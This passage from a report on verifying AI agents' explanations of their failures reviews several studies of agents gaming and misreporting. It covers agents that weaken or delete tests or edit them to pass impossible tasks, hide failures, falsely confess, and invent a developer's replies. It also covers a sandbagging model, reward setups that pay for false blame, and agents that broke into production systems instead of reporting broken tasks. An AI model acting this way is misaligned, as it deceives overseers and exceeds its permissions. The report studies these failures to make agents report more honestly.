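The two pass rates can also be used to estimate the chance that the repair would have prevented any one of the original failures. If the repair never turns a success into a failure, it would have rescued 55 of every 90 failed runs, or about 61%. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 65 of 90, or 72%. The complaint about the tool is therefore more likely right than wrong for a given failure, but roughly a third of the failures would have happened anyway. The tool may still have been a sufficient cause of some of these, as in the case of the crashed server and the endless loop.

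The comparison requires fresh runs in the original environment. An agent that passes half its attempts has an even chance of passing after a useless repair, so a single success proves little. Canale and Soulis therefore compare each correction with a placebo. They restore the state before the mistake, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. For the placebo, they restore the same state, replay the original action and let the agent continue another five times. They credit the correction only with the difference between the two sets of results.

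A repair can also change too much to identify the cause. In the case of the silent app, a later workaround bypassed a large part of the sound processing and worked. Because it bypassed other components as well as the function the agent had blamed, its success did not show that the function was at fault.

The agent should not make or approve the repair alone. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that agents assigned to repair tests sometimes weakened the checks or deleted tests to get a pass. Such a repair would raise the pass rate and make the original complaint seem correct. An attempt that does nothing, or one with a known mistake, should still fail after the repair.

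Full reruns take a lot of resources, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that they are hard to interpret because later steps may differ for unrelated reasons. Repeating the runs averages out some of this variation but takes even more resources. When 40 runs are impractical, restarting from just before the alleged fault is a reasonable compromise if the saved state is complete.

### Give an unclear instruction to two readers

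Rerunning the agent is a poor way to test whether an instruction was ambiguous, because the same model may read an ambiguous instruction the same way every time. Rewriting the request and trying again is not much better, since extra detail can also help an agent that misread a clear request.

One way to test whether an instruction was ambiguous is to give the original request and the project files to two competent people who have not seen the agent's work or each other's answers. Each writes down what they would deliver. If they describe different results and both readings are reasonable, the instruction is ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the agent, the agent probably misread the instruction.

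The readers may agree on the result the user asked for but disagree on how the agent should have reached it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who locate a failure at different steps because one expects the agent to start with a web search and the other thinks starting with code is acceptable. Only a disagreement about what the user asked for is evidence that the instruction was at fault.

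If two people read the same request, disagreement is stronger evidence that it was ambiguous than agreement is that it was clear. If 30% of competent readers would interpret the request differently from the rest, two readers would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Colleagues who know the project well will agree even more often because they can fill in missing details from memory, so at least one reader should know only what the agent could have known.

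The two readers can also say whether they would have asked a question before starting. If both would have, the agent probably should have asked too.

### Ask a reader who did not do the work

When a claim blames a tool or test, an independent reader is most useful if the earlier checks give mixed results. The reader can be a person or a model in a new conversation. Models judge code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they wrote it.

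Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite another experiment on this effect, in which researchers changed only the apparent source of false statements in mathematical and logical reasoning, for example from the model's own thoughts to a user or a tool. Models then explicitly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often. *CARE* also uses a separate model to diagnose its customer-service agent's failures, on the grounds that a model diagnosing itself would reinforce its own errors.

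The reader should see the request, the full record and the environment's logs before reading the agent's explanation, which might otherwise limit what they look for. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) also usefully instructs a model to support any change of answer with an exact quotation from the record, and not to change its answer merely to seem responsive. Without these precautions, a model could move the blame just because a user asked "Are you sure?"

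Checking records by hand is slow. Experts in a study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each longer record, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes for each shorter one. A reader also cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. If the record does not show the server's load, a second reader can only guess whether the server was at fault.

### How well models diagnose other agents' failures

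Researchers have tried to automate this last step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of agents. A model reads the record of each failure and names the agent and step responsible. The correct answer is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

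Those results are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* tested newer models on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the shorter records and 82% of the longer ones. It named the right step in 51% of the shorter records and 36% of the longer ones. The percentages imply that there were only 63 shorter and 28 longer records, so small differences between models mean little. The improvement over the earlier results is large, but Claude Opus 5 still missed the right step in about half of the shorter records and nearly two-thirds of the longer ones.

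Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers that the benchmark does not accept. For MP-Bench, which allows several causes per failure, In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

Models then ranked the steps, and the researchers scored how well each ranking matched the experts' priorities, with 1 as a perfect match. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on longer records and 0.79 on shorter ones, while a random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining it with two OpenAI models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82, so using different kinds of models together seems to help.

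In and colleagues conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because they had to name a single cause, not because they lacked ability. This is probably only partly right. Newer models score much better than older ones even when the benchmark accepts only one answer, which suggests that the older models did lack some ability.

Another way to get reliable answers is to create the failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. *ReplayRCA* instead scores a diagnosis by whether the resulting correction makes the run succeed. On 62 failures, corrections from the best of 13 models raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than a placebo did, though that model's lead over the others was too small to be reliable. Five of the failures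 could not be repaired by any model.

A model could do well on all of these benchmarks without ever recognizing a broken tool, which seriously limits their use to someone deciding whether to believe an agent's complaint. In Who&When the correct answer is always an agent, in Who&When Pro the inserted error is always an agent's, and Canale and Soulis excluded runs that ended because of infrastructure problems. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) is somewhat closer to the user's problem because it uses naturally occurring failures, and one of its comparisons distinguishes between inheriting a wrong instruction and introducing a new error.

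### What FaithDetector can check

FaithDetector, an automatic tool that Yang and colleagues built, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the work. It flags claims that the record contradicts or does not support. A user could run it on a statement such as "the test failed because the server was down" to see whether the agent had any evidence for it.

In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, 91% of the claims the detector flagged were unfaithful (its precision), and it flagged 87% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). These rates imply about 42 false alarms and 63 missed unfaithful claims. F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The detector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 93.06%. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found only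 60% of them, and its macro-F1 was 80.42%.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a report that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The file had not existed before, and the command had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

The 93.06% figure probably overstates how well the detector would handle complaints about the environment. Yang and colleagues left out claims they could not settle from the record, which would often include complaints about an unmonitored server. The score also combines all kinds of claims, so accuracy on explanations of failure could be quite different. The sessions came from public software projects. They also caution that their labels may share errors with the detector.

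A claim flagged as unfaithful can still be true, so the flag gives the user a reason to look for evidence but doesn't prove that the agent was to blame.

### How checkers get it wrong

The record of a run shows every action the agent took but often little about the environment, so the environment's part in a failure is easy to overlook. The experts who labeled Who&When sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. A reviewer who reads only the transcript skips this check and may blame the agent for not finding information that was never there. The experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

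Reviewing models may also blame the agent by default. In the role experiment, every model chose external causes less often as an observer than as the actor. The usual way of scoring reviewers does little to discourage this. In Dong and colleagues' sample of 150 computer-use failures, a reviewer that always blamed the agent would have been right 81% of the time without finding any environment faults. Canale and Soulis cite a similar shortcut on existing benchmarks, where always naming the last step is correct in 67% to 96% of cases.

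A user can make a reviewer less likely to blame the wrong cause by saying that acceptable answers include the agent, a tool, a test, an instruction, several of these, or "cannot tell". The request also should not suggest that the tests are defective, because a model looking for defective tests will report some that are sound.

A team can also test the reviewer on failures with known causes, for example by slowing down a server to cause 20 failures and putting bugs in the code to cause 20 more. If the reviewer blames the server in 16 of the slow-server cases and 3 of the others, its reporting rate is 80% and its false-blame rate is 15%, although both are rough estimates from so few cases. If environment faults cause 15.3% of failures in ordinary work, a reviewer with these rates would be right only about 49% of the time when it blames the environment. It is therefore worth running the repair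 test before rebuilding a server because of such a verdict.

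## Training and rewarding agents to name the true cause

Checking an agent's explanation takes time, so it would help if the agent named the right cause in the first place. Developers have tried better instructions, special training and a way to report broken tasks. Some of these methods work fairly well, but some also make a model admit to mistakes it did not make.

### Asking for objectivity or honesty

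Li and colleagues warn that telling a model to "be objective" typically produces defensive explanations, because the model sticks to its assigned role. They do not report an experiment on this instruction. They also warn that making a model argue the opposite side can lead it to blame itself without grounds. In their accuracy test, adding a critical observer did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

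Asking a model to be honest can help when it has the right information but gives a false answer. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied models in five such situations. Training on general examples of honesty raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. But an agent that has misread a log does not know its explanation is false, and asking it to be honest gives it no new information about the cause.

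### Training on failures with known causes

Li and colleagues' own remedy is a model called ReTAS, short for "Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis." They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their search-and-answer cases to explain each result in three steps:

1. In the thesis, the model gives the reaction typical of its role. An executor complains that the documents are incomplete, while a reviewer accuses the executor of a mistake.
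2. In the antithesis, it checks that reaction against the question and the evidence.
3. In the synthesis, it gives a verdict (missing evidence, faulty reasoning or no fault) and chooses whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples. It was given the true cause of each failure but had to write as if it were working out the cause. For every question, it wrote one example from each role, and both examples had to reach the same verdict. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate these examples.

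The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote eight responses to each case. The score was

*R* = *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ + 4*R*₃

where *R*₁ rewards the three-step format, *R*₂ the correct cause, and *R*₃ the correct answer to the original question. If each reward is either 0 or 1, a well-formatted response with the right answer and the wrong cause scores 5, while one with the right cause and the wrong answer scores only 3.

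The table shows how often different versions of the model named the right cause and how often they shifted the blame, that is, blamed the search as executor but the reasoning as observer.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, FinQA | Accuracy, Spider | Shifted blame, FinQA | Shifted blame, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.0% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompt describing the three steps | 57.6% | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
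| Imitation training only | 67.7% | 61.2% | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Full ReTAS | 71.2% | 61.4% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| ReTAS without the cause reward | 65.5% | 56.3% | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| ReTAS without the answer reward | 68.2% | 58.3% | 15.9% | 22.8% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation training, and on Spider the full reinforcement learning stage added almost nothing to accuracy. Without the cause reward, the model was less accurate after reinforcement learning than after imitation training alone, and on Spider it shifted the blame more than twice as often. Rewarding only the format and the right answer seems to have made its explanations worse.

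Removing the answer reward also lowered attribution accuracy and reduced the final-answer score on FinQA from 72.1 to 68.3. Removing the format reward reduced that score to 69.4, but Li and colleagues do not report the attribution accuracy for that version.

ReTAS did better than larger untrained models, but its 61.4% on Spider is still below the 65.0% that a model would get by labeling every case "correct." On ambiguous records of failures between agents, ReTAS shifted the blame in 11 of 100 cases, compared with 29 for the untrained model. Those records have no right answer, so the improvement is in consistency rather than accuracy, and a model could be perfectly consistent by always blaming the agent.

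The method also needs thousands of failures with known causes, which ordinary work does not provide. Developers could create some by planting faults, but a model trained this way might learn to recognize planted faults without getting better at finding natural ones.

### When only success earns a reward

A developer who rewards an agent only for solving tasks may get very different reports from one training run to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, so a program could check every answer. They rewarded the model only for solving the puzzle. Before this training, it often admitted its failures.

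Feng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times, changing only the random choices involved. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average they admitted 63%, compared with 68% before the training. How often a model admitted failure therefore depended largely on chance, and the reward did not consistently teach models to hide it.

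The same thing happened with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training did not specify when to use it, the final models used it from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of the 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. This suggests that a developer who wants reliable reports should specify exactly when the agent should make them.

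Rewarding only success penalizes the whole response when an attempt fails, including an honest admission at the end. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, Feng and colleagues exempted the admission from this penalty, and the rate of admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-up experiments did not show that the exemption made the rate more consistent.

Developers can also reward a model directly for admitting failure. In the study's programming experiments, this restored reporting when the model still admitted failure occasionally, but not once it had stopped entirely. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model sometimes does, so it is better to add the reward before the admissions stop.

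Another method penalized the model for moving too far from its starting behavior on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation in admissions between runs, but made the small model somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

These experiments used fairly simple tasks and mostly small models, and smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi models did not show such large differences. The experiments also measured whether a model admits failure, not whether it names the right cause. Still, an unchanged benchmark score does not guarantee that a retrained agent reports its failures as honestly as before.

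### Training models to confess

Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded admissions more directly. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, they trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession when asked. After an ordinary response, the model had to list the instructions and goals the response should have met, explain how well it had met them, and note any ambiguity in them. A separate model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy.

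*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the reward for the confession did not depend on performance in the original task. If it had, the model could have earned more by hiding a mistake than by confessing to it.

In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Five of these evaluations tested for hallucinations, which are made-up facts. The table gives the average shares of all responses.

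| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Response contained a hallucination** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| **Response did not contain one** | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These four figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 / 42.1). But it also confessed in about 21% of responses with no hallucination (11.0 / 53.2), and about 22% of its confessions were false.

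A developer who counted only confessions would overestimate how often the model hallucinated. OpenAI's researchers did not test explanations of failed tasks, where the rate of false self-blame could be quite different.

Models without confession training also admit to things they have not done. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model admitted that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said that 40% of its correct solutions were wrong. If a quarter of its solutions were wrong, about 61% of its admissions would be false.

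The rate of false confession varies a great deal between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether models would confess to habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four such habits, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. With only 40 questions per habit, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between Llama and the Qwen models is large.

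Confession training also cannot reveal a mistake that the model does not recognize. If an agent keeps clicking beside a button but believes the button is broken, it will honestly report a broken button.

### Giving agents a way to report a broken task

An agent may also hide an environment fault because it has no acceptable way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass such a task only by cheating, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognizes them.

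Specific instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler tasks. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When told to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Telling an agent what to do about a faulty test may work better than a general request to be objective.

On harder tasks from larger software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time despite similarly strict instructions. The set-up kept reporting failed tests and prompting the agent to try again, so an agent that had correctly identified the problem could not stop. Zhong and colleagues then added an option to flag the task for human intervention, which ended the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

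An option to stop also makes it easier for agents to give up on a task that works. The researchers found that performance on the original tasks fell relatively little, which suggests that the agents did not often flag working tasks as broken.

The lack of such an option may have contributed to a serious incident at OpenAI. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an internal security evaluation in which agents encountered tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects, and eventually broke into the production systems of a major AI platform. The 198 tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of what the agents discussed among themselves.

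OpenAI later listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. It proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

Newer models still often carry on when they are allowed to stop. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told agents to answer "STOP" and name what was missing if a task had become impossible. Human reviewers checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

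GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, but still carried on with 23.5% of the altered tasks on average. The worst, Qwen3.5-9B, carried on with 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases in which an agent had carried on and produced an answer. In 91 of them, the agent had answered without using any of the required tools. This is similar to the session in which an agent invented a developer's replies when the tool for asking questions was broken.

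Far fewer impossible tasks went ahead when one model planned the task before another carried it out. The best pair went ahead with only 2.6% of them. But Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that stopped every task would have scored a perfect 0%. Without tests on tasks that can be completed, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgment and how much from excessive caution.

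The wording of the option matters too, because an agent may see a conflict without knowing which instruction to follow. In one version of the coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the prompt gives the specification priority over any test that contradicts it and tells the agent to leave that test failing. It adds, "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome." A user could put similar wording in an ordinary request.

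### When false blame pays

An agent rewarded for reporting broken tasks could earn the reward by reporting faults that do not exist. A small example with invented numbers shows when an agent would gain by doing this.

Suppose an agent earns *v* if it blames the environment and the developer accepts the claim, and 0 if it admits its own failure. If the claim is false, a check catches it with probability *p*, and the agent then loses *c*. On average, a false claim earns

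(1 − *p*)*v* − *pc*

False claims therefore earn more reward than honest admissions when *p* is below *v* / (*v* + *c*). With *v* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one third. If checks catch only 20% of false claims, each one earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. If they catch 50%, each one loses 0.25 on average. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns more reward more common, even if the agent never does this calculation or intends to deceive anyone.

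Setting *v* to zero would remove the reward for false claims, but it would also make cheating more attractive when a task really is broken. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for cheating successfully and −1 if a check catches it. Models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating on the harder tasks. With a 42% catch rate, the average reward for cheating is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, which is better than a reward of 0 for a truthful report but worse than a reward of 0.5.

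A developer might instead keep *v* at 0.5 and make the penalty for false claims very high. But checks also reject some true claims. In the earlier example with 40 planted faults, the reviewer would catch 85% of false claims about the server but reject 20% of true ones.

| Penalty *c* | Average reward for a false claim | Average reward for a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 1 | −0.78 | 0.20 |
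| 4 | −3.33 | −0.40 |

False claims still raise the agent's average reward slightly under the smallest penalty. Under the largest, an agent that correctly reports a slow server does worse on average than one that takes the blame, so training would teach agents not to make true reports. With this reviewer, any penalty between about 0.09 and 2 discourages false claims and still rewards true ones. If the reviewer rejected true and false claims equally often, as it would by guessing, no penalty could do both.

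Better checks make it less important to set the penalty exactly right. The checks need reliable evidence, and an agent that can change its own logs could make a false claim harder to catch. *Truthgate* (2026) tests coding agents against a record they cannot edit.

Heavy penalties can also discourage an unsure agent from reporting the likely cause. Suppose a correct report that the server was slow earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 4. Even with a perfect check, an agent that is 80% sure the server was slow would expect a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4 for reporting it. It would do better to blame its own code, although the server is four times as likely to be at fault. Developers can avoid this by letting the agent report a suspicion without a penalty, as long as it says what it has not checked. The agent could then write, "The program timed out, and I could not see the server's load,"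 and the user would know where to look.
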